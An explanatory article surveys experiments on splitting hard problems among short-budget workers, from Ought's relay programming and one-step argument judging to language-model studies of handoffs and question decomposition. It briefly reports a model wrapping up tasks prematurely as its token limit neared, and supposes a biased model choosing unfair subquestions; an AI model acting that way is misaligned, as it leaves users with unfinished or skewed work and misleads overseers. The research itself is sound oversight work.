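# Empirical results on splitting hard problems among workers with short time budgets

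## The question and how it is tested

Researchers study whether many people with ten minutes each can solve a problem that takes one person hours by splitting it up, and how much more total effort this takes. The question arose in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It has since become a practical one in software engineering, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text before it has to stop or start afresh. The workers in the experiments are therefore sometimes people and sometimes language-model agents, programs in which a model works in steps, reading files, running code and acting on the results.

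Groups can do more than individuals, and assembly lines show that some work can be divided into short, simple pieces. It is much less clear whether a group can solve a hard problem when no member does a large part of the thinking, and whether this works for most hard problems or only for a few that are easy to divide.

### Where the question came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem in general form in *Capability amplification*, a post from October 2016. Capability amplification turns a weak policy (a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does) into a stronger one, typically by running the weak policy many times and combining the results. Christiano expected the stronger policy to use far more computation. In the post's example, a question-answering system cannot say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but it can answer simpler questions.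 A person with twenty seconds asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

Christiano thought the most useful experiments would start with people, by taking a human who thinks for an hour, running many copies, and finding a way for the copies to work together. The obstacle that interested him most was a concept slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand. Suppose that people who have never learned calculus, and who each have only one day, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them can learn the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a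 hard problem" and offered no solution.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up the question under the name factored cognition. Its hypothesis is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly breaking them down into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing the larger task. Someone working on part of a hard physics problem, for example, need not know that it has anything to do with physics. This requirement is much stricter than in ordinary teamwork, where colleagues normally all know what the project is.

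Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question. During that time, they can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. This is one step of amplification, and it adds up to 25 hours of labour. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the total can pass 2,500 hours, although nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes.

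Splitting problems this way is attractive for AI safety because of the training data it can produce. A machine-learning system can imitate people's reasoning only if somebody has recorded it, and short, explicit steps in narrow contexts are easier to record than long private thought. A later tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that explicit steps let people supervise how a language model reaches its answer, not just the answer itself.

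In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been reading Christiano's posts, turned the idea into a game called relay programming. The game master emails a programming puzzle to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with the email that the second player will receive. New players continue in the same way until one solves the puzzle. Shlegeris's example, from a website of mathematical programming puzzles called Project Euler, was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five permutations of its digits are cubes. He did not know how to solve it and did not expect to get far in ten minutes, but he was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it alone in five hours.

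Shlegeris imagined that the team would keep a stack of tasks at the top of the email, with the next task first. A first player who sees three possible approaches might add three tasks, each to investigate one approach and summarise how promising it looks, rather than try any of them. Below these, the player would add a fourth task, to read the summaries, pursue the best approach, and return to the summaries if it fails. If the stack runs out and the current player sees no way forward, the next player would sum up the lessons so far and start on something new. Some players might only condense earlier players' memos.

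Shlegeris left open how much slower this would be than working alone. He guessed that it depends on the length of the turn, since ten-second turns seemed impossible and two-week turns quite a bit easier. He also expected the slowdown to vary by task. Building the visible part of a web application often follows an obvious order, and a programmer can improve the last person's code without much context, so he guessed that the work would take less than twice as long (more if the previous programmer had a very different style). His example at the other extreme was translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, with access to the internet but not to translation tools. He doubted that any number of copies of himself, each working for ten minutes, could do it well. He conceded that the example was unfair, because the translation would take him a long time even without interruptions,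 and he asked readers for tasks that take an hour alone but become far harder in the game. Ought later ran the game with volunteers.

### Turns, handoffs and the cost of catching up

A worker is one person, or one language-model agent in one context, that does part of a task. The per-worker budget is the time, tokens or context that one worker may use before stopping. In Shlegeris's game, it is ten minutes. A handoff is when one worker passes unfinished work to another, and handoff bandwidth is how much information may be passed on, in characters, tokens or files. Orientation cost is the part of a worker's budget used to understand the task and the earlier work.

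Suppose each turn lasts b minutes and the worker spends r of them on orientation, leaving b − r minutes for new work. A problem that needs W minutes of solo effort then takes W/(b − r) turns, or W × b/(b − r) minutes in total. The slowdown is b/(b − r), which depends on both orientation time and turn length.

If a puzzle takes one person five hours and r is 6 minutes, ten-minute turns leave four minutes for new work, so the relay needs 75 players and twelve and a half hours, 2.5 times as long as one person working alone. Thirty-minute turns take only 1.25 times as long. The slowdown grows steeply as r approaches b. In a ten-minute turn, 9 minutes of catching up means a tenfold slowdown, and 9.8 minutes a fiftyfold one. If r reaches b, players spend their whole turns catching up and never finish the puzzle, however many of them there are. Shlegeris's guesses can be put in these terms. Ten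 seconds is too short even to read most problems, and a slowdown below two for web programming implies that catching up takes less than half a turn.

The formula holds r fixed, which favors the relay, because notes pile up and take longer to read. Suppose orientation takes two minutes at first and twelve seconds longer with each new turn. Forty ten-minute turns then yield 164 minutes of new work and the forty-first yields none, so adding more players can't solve the five-hour puzzle. This is why Shlegeris's memo-condensing players could save the team time. With r at 6 minutes, a player who spends a turn tidying the notes gives up four minutes of progress. If the tidier notes reduce r to 5 minutes for later players, the team recovers the loss after four more turns.

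More bandwidth does not solve the problem either. A short note is quick to read but may omit something the next worker needs. The drop in success when a worker receives a compressed account instead of the full history is called handoff loss. A complete record avoids this loss but may take the entire turn to read. Christiano's proposal partly addresses this by allowing messages to contain pointers, which are references to large bodies of material that the recipient can open piece by piece. The recipient still has to know which piece to open. A self-contained subtask helps more, because the worker has only the subtask to read. In the puzzle about cubes, for instance, someone could write a function that sorts the digits of a number without knowing about the puzzle.

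### Language models as workers with short turns

Language models read and write text in tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including the reply it is writing. Each message and reply in a conversation takes up more of the window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's support page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages.

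That window holds a lot of reading for one turn, but long projects still overflow it. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, writes that a 24-hour run will not fit in any window that developers now plan, and quotes Anthropic's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. An agent in a fresh window is like the next player in the relay, and must use part of its token budget to read the notes and files that earlier agents left. If it reads 600,000 tokens of code and notes out of a million, it has 400,000 left for new work, so the same factor of 2.5 applies. Even a single long conversation can contain handoffs. When a chat nears the limit, Anthropic's software summarises the earlier messages to make room, and the model continues from the summary much as a new worker would from a note.

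Unlike a person working under a time limit, a model becomes less accurate as its context window fills. Anthropic calls this effect context rot, and it is referred to below as context degradation. In the formula above, longer turns always help because orientation takes up a smaller share of each turn. For a model, a longer turn can also make each step worse, so a fresh start may be worth the repeated orientation.

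Limits can also change behaviour before a worker reaches them. Some Claude models receive a count of their remaining tokens after each use of a tool. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared its limit. The company's engineers responded by resetting the context partway through, and now cite the episode as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated as models improve.

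### Relays, parallel splits and trees

In a relay, workers take turns on one task, each starting from what the last one left. Nobody has to plan the division in advance, but the total time is the sum of the turns, and an early error can be passed on to every later worker. In a parallel split, workers do different pieces at the same time. This can be much faster than a relay, though it doesn't necessarily take less total effort. It depends on decomposition, which means someone must divide the task into subtasks beforehand and combine the answers afterwards, and workers cannot use each other's findings while they work. In a tree, a worker who receives a question can pass subquestions to other workers, who can do the same, and the answers go back to whoever asked. Ought's 100 assistants, each with 100 assistants of their own, form a tree.

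Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built sequential and parallel teams of language models. In the sequential team, a planner breaks a question into ordered steps, each worker takes one step with an equal share of the budget and passes a message forward, and an aggregator writes the final answer. In one parallel version, the planner looks for roughly independent subtasks, which the workers solve simultaneously. Tran and Kiela treat the sequential team as the closest counterpart to a single agent. Both follow a single chain of reasoning, and the main difference is that the team must put its intermediate results into messages.

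### What a fair test needs

To test whether splitting a problem works well, researchers need to compare the team with a single worker. In an equal-budget comparison, both may spend the same total time or tokens, so they differ in how the work is divided. If thirty people work on a puzzle for ten minutes each, the single worker may spend up to five hours on it. If the single worker got only ten minutes, a better result from the team would show only that more labour helps.

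Evaluations of language models have often skipped this step. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) re-examined seven reasoning strategies, including debates between several models, on five datasets with the compute budget included in the measurement. The baseline was self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question repeatedly and the most common answer is used. It often beat the more elaborate methods when given as much compute. Tran and Kiela make the same complaint about agent teams, which typically use more tokens than the single agents they are supposed to outperform. They therefore fix the number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The choice of unit matters because a budget in minutes counts the time a human team spends rereading its notes, while a budget in thinking tokens does not count a model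 team's reading of its messages, only its reasoning about them.

Information theory also gives a reason to expect the single agent to do well on equal terms. A team passes on a message M, which it produces from the single agent's full context C. If Y is the correct answer, the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, gives I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), so the message cannot carry more information about the answer than the full context does. Tran and Kiela extend this to error rates. An agent that holds C could write M itself and then answer exactly as the recipient would, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than the recipient's.

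The argument is correct but applies more narrowly than it may seem to. It compares the best possible predictors with unlimited time to think, so by itself it does not show who does better under a deadline. It also assumes that the agent uses C perfectly. Tran and Kiela themselves point out that when an agent works from a degraded version of its context, the theorem no longer guarantees that it knows more than the message contains, and a team that filters or organises the material well may do better.

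The most informative tasks are those that the solo worker can sometimes do. If one worker can easily finish a task within a single turn, handoffs can only add overhead. If the solo worker fails every time, even with the whole team's budget, it is unclear whether a team failed because the work was split or because the problem was too hard.

This fits poorly with the original goal, which was to do what no single worker can. Christiano and colleagues faced this difficulty in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), where they trained models on tasks that an expert can decompose but cannot solve directly. They had no solo expert to compare against, so they used a model trained on the correct answers instead. Training by decomposition took modestly more steps and about twice as much computation per question. This comparison requires known answers, so it can't be made for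 unsolved problems.

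## Programmers working in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran Shlegeris's relay game for Ought, with volunteer programmers taking ten-minute turns on Project Euler puzzles. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone, which is two to nine times as long as a turn.

The answer to every puzzle is a single number, which the Project Euler website checks automatically. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Most puzzles need both a mathematical idea and a working program. The first player received only the puzzle, a shared Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. Later players received the document and editor as earlier players had left them. Time was short, but players could pass on notes and code of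 any length. Ought let the players divide the work as they liked because it wanted to see which methods they would come up with.

### Four solutions in 48 hours

At the end of the year, Ought (2018) counted 98 volunteers, who had made 281 attempts at 40 problems in about 47 hours of work. The organisers later put the totals at 103 volunteers and 48 hours. About 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and the volunteers solved four.

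The problems got little time, so four out of forty is not clearly a failure. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or on average 7.2 turns (72 minutes) per problem. That is within the range one person was expected to need alone, and the relay players also had to spend part of it reading each other's notes. The turns were also unevenly distributed. One chain had 41 players, which leaves an average of 63 minutes for each of the other 39 problems, and 15 problems got 50 minutes or less.

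The rules spread the work even more thinly. A player could take only one turn on a given problem, and a fairly small group did much of the work. These players had to keep moving to new problems, so their effort went into starting many chains rather than finishing a few.

The totals fit a wide range of slowdowns. Suppose that solo times range evenly from 20 to 90 minutes and that every problem gets exactly 72 minutes. A relay that works as fast as a solo programmer would then solve about 30 of the 40 problems. At half that speed it would solve about 9, and at a third about 2. Four solutions would mean a slowdown of roughly 2.7, or a little over six minutes of catching up in each ten-minute turn. This figure is plausible, but it relies on a made-up distribution of solo times and assumes that the problems got equal time, which they did not. Dividing all 48 hours by the four solutions gives 12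 hours per solution, which is 8 to 36 times the solo estimate. That method overstates the slowdown because it counts time spent on chains that ran out of players as time spent on the solved problems.

The volunteers' inexperience makes the result even harder to interpret. Ought observed that people usually needed several attempts to get used to the game. Players naturally try to get as far as they can in their ten minutes, but the team does better when each person makes a small contribution and leaves the next in a good position. The 98 volunteers made 281 attempts, so on average each had fewer than three chances to learn this. Their skill at the puzzles also varied a lot, and some could not have solved them alone either. Christiano's thought experiments avoid this problem because every worker is a copy of the same capable person.

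Ought had no matched group of programmers working alone, so nobody knows how much of the relay's low score came from splitting the work and how much from the difficulty of the puzzles. If similar programmers had each spent 72 minutes alone on one of the same forty problems and solved thirty in total, the relay's four would look very poor. If they had solved six, most of the difficulty would lie in the puzzles.

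### Four of the puzzles

The relay worked well on a puzzle about school attendance. In The Algorithms' *Prize Strings*, a page from an open-source code collection, a school records whether each child is on time, late or absent every day. A child loses a prize by being late more than once or absent three days in a row, and the puzzle asks how many 30-day records win a prize. There are about 200 trillion possible records, too many to list, but a program can count the winning ones without listing them. Only two facts about a record matter for the remaining days: whether the child has already been late, and whether the current run of absences is zero, one or two days long. That makes six cases, and the program updates the count for each one day by day. Three players got the right answer in at most 30 minutes, each quickly building on the last one's work. That is within the solo range, so there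 is no visible slowdown. The puzzle also states that exactly 43 of the 81 possible four-day records win, so a new player can test the program without studying the code first.

Project Euler's *Empty Chairs* (2014) takes more mathematics before any code is useful. Knights enter a room one at a time and sit at a round table with N chairs. Each picks at random a chair with no occupied neighbour, until no such chair is left. The puzzle asks for the expected fraction of empty chairs when N is 10^18, to fourteen decimal places. No computer can simulate that many chairs, but each new knight splits a row of available chairs into two rows that no longer affect each other. If f(n) is the expected number of knights who will sit in a row of n available chairs, then

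f(n) = 1 + (2/n) × (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 2)).

At a round table, the first knight leaves a row of N − 3 available chairs, so the expected number of knights is 1 + f(N − 3), where f(n) is the expected number seated in a row of n available chairs. This gives an empty fraction of 1/2 for four chairs and 5/9 for six, matching the values given in the puzzle. The fraction is stable to fourteen decimals within a few dozen chairs, so the puzzle's huge N doesn't matter. Seven relay players made significant progress on a heavily mathematical solution but did not finish it. A completed formula like this one is easy to pass on, since it fits on one line and the next player can check it against the two known values. Passing on a partial derivation is much harder, because the next player has to work out why it was going to succeed.

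Project Euler's geometry puzzle *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009) asks how much of the area under a certain jagged curve lies inside a given circle, rounded to eight decimal places. After thirteen attempts, the players' answer was off by one in the last place. The height of the curve is an infinite sum of smaller and smaller zigzags, and a program that stops after k terms gets the height wrong by at most 2^−k. An error in the eighth decimal could come from using too few terms, from adding up the area on too coarse a grid, or from slightly misplacing a point where the curve crosses the circle. The answer would be good enough for almost any practical purpose, but Project Euler accepts only the exact digits, so this chain counts among the 36 failures.

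The longest chain, in which 41 relay players took turns, achieved the least for its effort. Its problem was Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, which asks how many numbers below 10^40 contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighbouring digits that always differ by one. (45656 meets only the second condition.) A program can build such numbers digit by digit, remembering only the last digit and which digits have appeared so far. The players' code used a bitmask, a row of yes-or-no marks for the ten digits, to record which digits had appeared, but one line wrongly set the mark for the number's first digit to "no". The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there at the end.

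A very small test might have exposed this bug. The only qualifying number below 10^10 is 9876543210, and its only 9 is the first digit. A program with the bug never registers that 9, so if the rest of the code was correct, it would have found no qualifying numbers below 10^10 instead of one. Somebody had to think of this test, though, because Project Euler gives a sample count for the school records puzzle but not for this one.

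Forty-one turns add up to 6 hours and 50 minutes. If one person would have solved the puzzle in at most 90 minutes, the relay took at least four and a half times as long. This is the experiment's strongest evidence of a large slowdown, and it comes from one bug in one chain.

### Why bugs survive short turns

To find a bug, a programmer usually has to understand both what the problem requires and how the existing code tries to do it. Suppose this takes twelve minutes and the search takes another five. One person working alone would find the bug in seventeen minutes. In a relay with ten-minute turns, every player runs out of time before starting the search, so 41 players do no better than one player with a single turn.

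Writing new code is often easier to divide than debugging, because one player can describe the next piece in a sentence. Players can't describe a fix that narrowly until someone has found the bug. A partial search for a bug is also hard to hand over. A note saying that the first half of the program looks fine saves time only if the next player trusts whoever wrote it. Ought found that players who were strangers had little reason for such trust, and earlier players did sometimes introduce bugs.

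Ought advised writing tests for the parts of a problem as the work goes along. The player who has just written a piece of code then writes its test while still understanding it. Later players can run the test in seconds without having to understand the code.

### Writing for the next player

One participant later described how much the turns differed. On some problems, the player could quickly understand the puzzle and the solution so far. On others, the player found a ten-page document of everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to rephrase them. The player made the most progress when the notes set out a definite job. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a function that quickly decides whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without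 understanding the whole puzzle.

Getting oriented in the ten-page document took the whole turn, while the primality test was a self-contained subtask. The participant added that players could not always find such subtasks, and gave debugging as an example.

Players developed their own ways of organising the notes. They marked contributions with square brackets and strikethrough to show newcomers what to read and what to skip. The document for the puzzle *Prime Triples Geometric Sequence* became so messy that some players spent their turns cleaning it up and writing out clear next actions. In at least one document, players proposed setting aside turns only for organising, much as Shlegeris had imagined. Ought also recommended restating the problem in simpler terms and keeping a task list that separates steps someone could start now from those that are still too vague.

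Goldhaber drew two more lessons from watching the games. Software for this kind of work should let players hide whatever the next person does not need. A player should also decide what form the result should take before handing over a piece of a problem, so that the next player knows when the piece is finished and others can use the result without reading how it was produced.

These habits are sensible, but the support for them comes from impressions, because Ought did not compare chains that used them with chains that did not. The chains were also too short for tidying to help much. The average problem got only seven turns, so a tidying turn that needed four more turns to make up for the time it took was a poor use of time.

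### What the organisers concluded, and later tests with models

Ought called its experiments of this period exploratory, and reported that it had mostly learned how to run informative experiments. It did not think it had learned anything substantial about which ways of dividing problems are most promising. The organisers later concluded that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on Project Euler problems, though they had made no rigorous comparison and thought practised players might do better. Goldhaber could not tell whether the difficulty came from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software.

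This caution seems right for the overall success rate. The *Step Numbers* chain supports the narrower conclusion that adding players does not reliably fix an error that takes longer than one turn to understand. One chain is not enough to show how often that happens.

No published study appears to have repeated the game with language models, and the original puzzles would now be a poor test. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems by 26 model configurations. They measured difficulty by the times of the five fastest human solvers. By April 2026, the strongest models had an even chance of solving problems that took those solvers about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and that time was doubling roughly every 75 days. Puzzles that take a volunteer 20 to 90 minutes are well within a single model's ability, and the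 model may also have seen published solutions to the older ones. A useful repeat would need much harder problems, or turns of only a few thousand tokens.

The same data weakly suggest that elaborate ways of organising the work scale less well to problems that take people longer. For 20 of the 25 configurations that Holmes and Schmitt could fit, the tokens spent per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time. In the other five, the model ran inside a larger solving loop, a category that includes systems that repeatedly break a problem down or retry it. The estimates for these five are very uncertain, and one rests on just four problems.

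Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran the closest later test of a relay, using larger programs, in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They gave models three hard tasks, each to rebuild an existing program. They passed one agent's code to a chain of fresh sessions, each starting with an empty conversation, and compared this with an agent that kept resuming its old conversation. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks. On one task, a tool for viewing the differences between files, they also finished clearly ahead with the newer of the two models tested. So the handoffs did not hold these agents back as they seem to have held back the volunteers. But the agents could run the original program on any input and compare its output with their own, while the *Step Numbers* players had only a website that told them whether their final answer was right.

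Ought did not continue the relay. It was already running experiments with trees of subquestions, but these grew unwieldy as well. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any task complex enough to be interesting needed an extremely large tree. This was one reason Ought switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of judging other people's answers.

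## Judges who see one step of an argument

Ought ran its experiments with trees of subquestions in a web app called Mosaic. At first it tested the app only informally, with one person filling in a whole tree (Ought, 2018). Such tests can't show the effect of isolation, because a person who writes every branch remembers the others. In late 2018, groups of 7 to 10 people met online for seven one-hour sessions. They worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and usually had 90 seconds for each task.

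Ought estimated that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, so the groups finished only a few. If those are hours of labour, the slowdown was about twelvefold, which leaves less than eight seconds of useful work in each 90-second task. If they are hours on the clock, the slowdown was greater, because several people were working at once. The organisers thought that rushing made the problems harder. They came to prefer limiting the amount of text passed in and out of each task, for example to 400 characters, over limiting time.

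In 2019, Ought used Mosaic to judge answers instead of producing them. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a new judge with a new pair of competing answers. If every judge asked all six, three further levels would need 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 more judges. One actual tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and was still unfinished after two months. Ought then had the experts agree on a single path to explore, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

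In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tried a simpler setup in which experts wrote a short argument in advance and each judge only had to say whether one step of it held.

### One argument in five steps

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it that the expert considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree, in which subclaims support the root claim and quotes from the review support each subclaim. A different expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be further quotes.

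One root claim, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer is glad that a film's political statement reached the whole world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises what the film says about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

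This tree has five steps. For the top step, judges saw the root claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. For each of the other steps, judges saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and up to 200 of rebuttal, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Nobody judging a step saw the review or the rest of the tree.

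At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. The step passes if this number is above a chosen threshold. Under a weakest-link rule, the root claim counts as true only if every step passes. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the step in this example would fail, so the root claim would not count as true even if the other four steps passed.

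The rule suits an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims, which was Ought's priority, but it can also reject many true ones. If each of five sound steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, the whole tree passes only 59 per cent of the time. Longer arguments pass even less often unless the individual judgments improve.

### How much the judges could tell

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added the layer of subclaims, for an average of 4.2 steps per tree.

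The depth-0 judges performed at chance, with a median estimate of 50 per cent for both true and false claims, indicating that people could not guess the answers from the wording. At depth 2, ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones were accepted under the best settings. This gives a precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) of 0.91, a recall (the share of true claims accepted) of 0.42 and an accuracy of 0.69.

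Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.8. Other settings at depth 2 did worse:

| Version | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, fitted | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, fitted | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
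| Depth 2, fitted | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The depth-0 row shows how much fitting can raise a score. Those judges had no evidence, yet the search found a setting that reached perfect precision by accepting only two claims. Calling every claim false would give an accuracy of 0.51, so a setting that reaches 0.55 is only slightly better than that.

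The fitted rule for depth 2 is also strange because it uses the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate that anyone gave. Each tree had about 32 judgments, so a single sceptic could cause a claim to be rejected. This worked better than averaging because the judges were credulous. Most steps had a mean estimate above 50 per cent, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Judges of the same step also disagreed widely. The rule makes use of the few who noticed a problem, but it would become harsher with more judges.

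Ought did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, because the gap between 0.65 and 0.69 accuracy is far too small. Only an improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 would show that dividing an argument among several judges helps, since a depth-1 tree has one step and its judge sees the whole argument. The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 shows that short quotes help people judge a claim about a text they have not read. Judges of the top step at depth 2 also had more to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims in addition to the rebuttals.

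It would have been more direct to compare Ought's judges with judges who read the whole depth-2 tree. In AI debate, a related method in which two debaters argue for different answers, the judge normally reads the entire exchange. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes later debate experiments that kept a restriction like Ought's, letting judges see only short verified quotes from a text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debates about scientific and technological discoveries. The questions were too different from Ought's to tell from the two sets of results whether seeing a whole argument is better than seeing one step.

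### Why false claims passed and true ones failed

Ought examined the errors under the middle setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 per cent. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", so someone who saw only these quotes could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as other remarks in the review made clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college.

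The second expert knew all this but still could not refute the claim, because the clues were scattered through a review that might run to 5,000 characters and a rebuttal could include only 200. This is a clear case of handoff loss. In some other trees, a 300-character quote would have been enough, so a slightly higher limit would have fixed them. When the correction depends on the whole review, no short extract is enough, and giving the same extract to more judges does not help.

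The tree about the banned film failed for a different reason. All four subclaims sound relevant, but none is evidence that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*, rather than glad that the film's artistic take on history would reach people. The judges overlooked this gap, and the rebutter could not point it out, because a quote can contradict a statement but cannot show that evidence for it is missing. Ought found this kind of oversight in eight of the nine false claims that passed, and overly complex steps in eight of the nine. Dividing the argument made each task short, but judges still had to weigh fine differences in wording between four subclaims and a root claim.

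Judges rejected true claims for partly the same reasons. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, so no single sentence shows that the film is avant-garde. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the rejections, so better preparation might have helped as much as better judging.

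Automated fact-checkers, which often split a claim into subclaims and check each one, have a similar problem. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which splitting did not consistently improve the results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each subclaim came with evidence matched to it and the verdicts on subclaims were reliable. With coarse evidence or noisy verdicts, it could make no difference or do harm. Ought's judges had evidence matched to each step, but their verdicts were very noisy.

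### Subquestions in fresh contexts

Language models made it easy to test isolated workers, since each subtask can go to a fresh context. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran early tests with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In one, GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, using separate queries to split a problem and to combine the results. Splitting raised accuracy from 2.8 to 22 per cent on the simplest problems, but accuracy with splitting fell to 0.9 per cent on problems with two more levels of nesting. Every step had to be right, as under Ought's weakest-link rule, and GPT-3 often got steps wrong.

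Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, ran a larger test in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether the reasoning that a model writes down is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determines the answer. They compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch:

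- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one context.
- In factored decomposition, it writes the subquestions (what breed is Scooby Doo, how big is that breed, how big is a pouch), answers each in a fresh context, and then uses the answers to choose.

Chain of thought was right 86.0 per cent of the time, chain-of-thought decomposition 85.6 per cent and factored decomposition 81.8 per cent. Writing subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and isolating them lowered it by about four more, partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. It might then repeat the same subquestion and still get no useful answer. Factored decomposition still did better than answering directly after seeing worked examples,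 which scored 79.7 per cent.

Isolation helped most when the question contained a misleading hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, by 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and by only 9.2 with factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a fresh context that doesn't include the user's opinion. With the hint present, factored decomposition was the most accurate of the three, at 72.6 per cent against 64.7 for chain of thought.

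Radhakrishnan and colleagues also inserted a mistake into the reasoning and had the model continue from there. This changed the final answer for 9.6 per cent of questions with chain of thought, 28.7 per cent with chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6 per cent with factored decomposition. The researchers count higher figures as better because they show that the model relies on its written steps. But for someone who only wants correct answers, they also mean that one worker's error is more likely to spoil the result. Most of the increase came from the question-and-answer format, and isolation added only about five points.

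Models newer than those of 2023 can still lose accuracy when they answer subquestions in isolation. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models subquestions that people had checked by hand, so a bad plan could not explain a failure. Splitting helped smaller models a great deal. Qwen2.5-72B went from 31.7 to 61.0 per cent on one set of questions when it answered each subquestion in isolation. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from 2025, fell from 53.9 to 46.1 per cent on another set. It scored 54.3 per cent with the same subquestions in a single context, so the loss came from the isolation. On all six sets, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with isolated subquestions than with a single context, probably because the full question helps a capable model work out which person or place a subquestion means.

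The gain in faithfulness has been harder to reproduce. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried factored decomposition on three newer models, using questions designed to bring out social biases. They measured the correlation between how strongly each detail influenced the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it. This correlation rose on all three models, from 0.62 to 0.72 in the largest case, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They also point out that the model still reads the whole input when it chooses its subquestions. A model biased by a job applicant's gender could ask about weaknesses for only one of two candidates, which would make the comparison unfair even though each isolated answer was fair.

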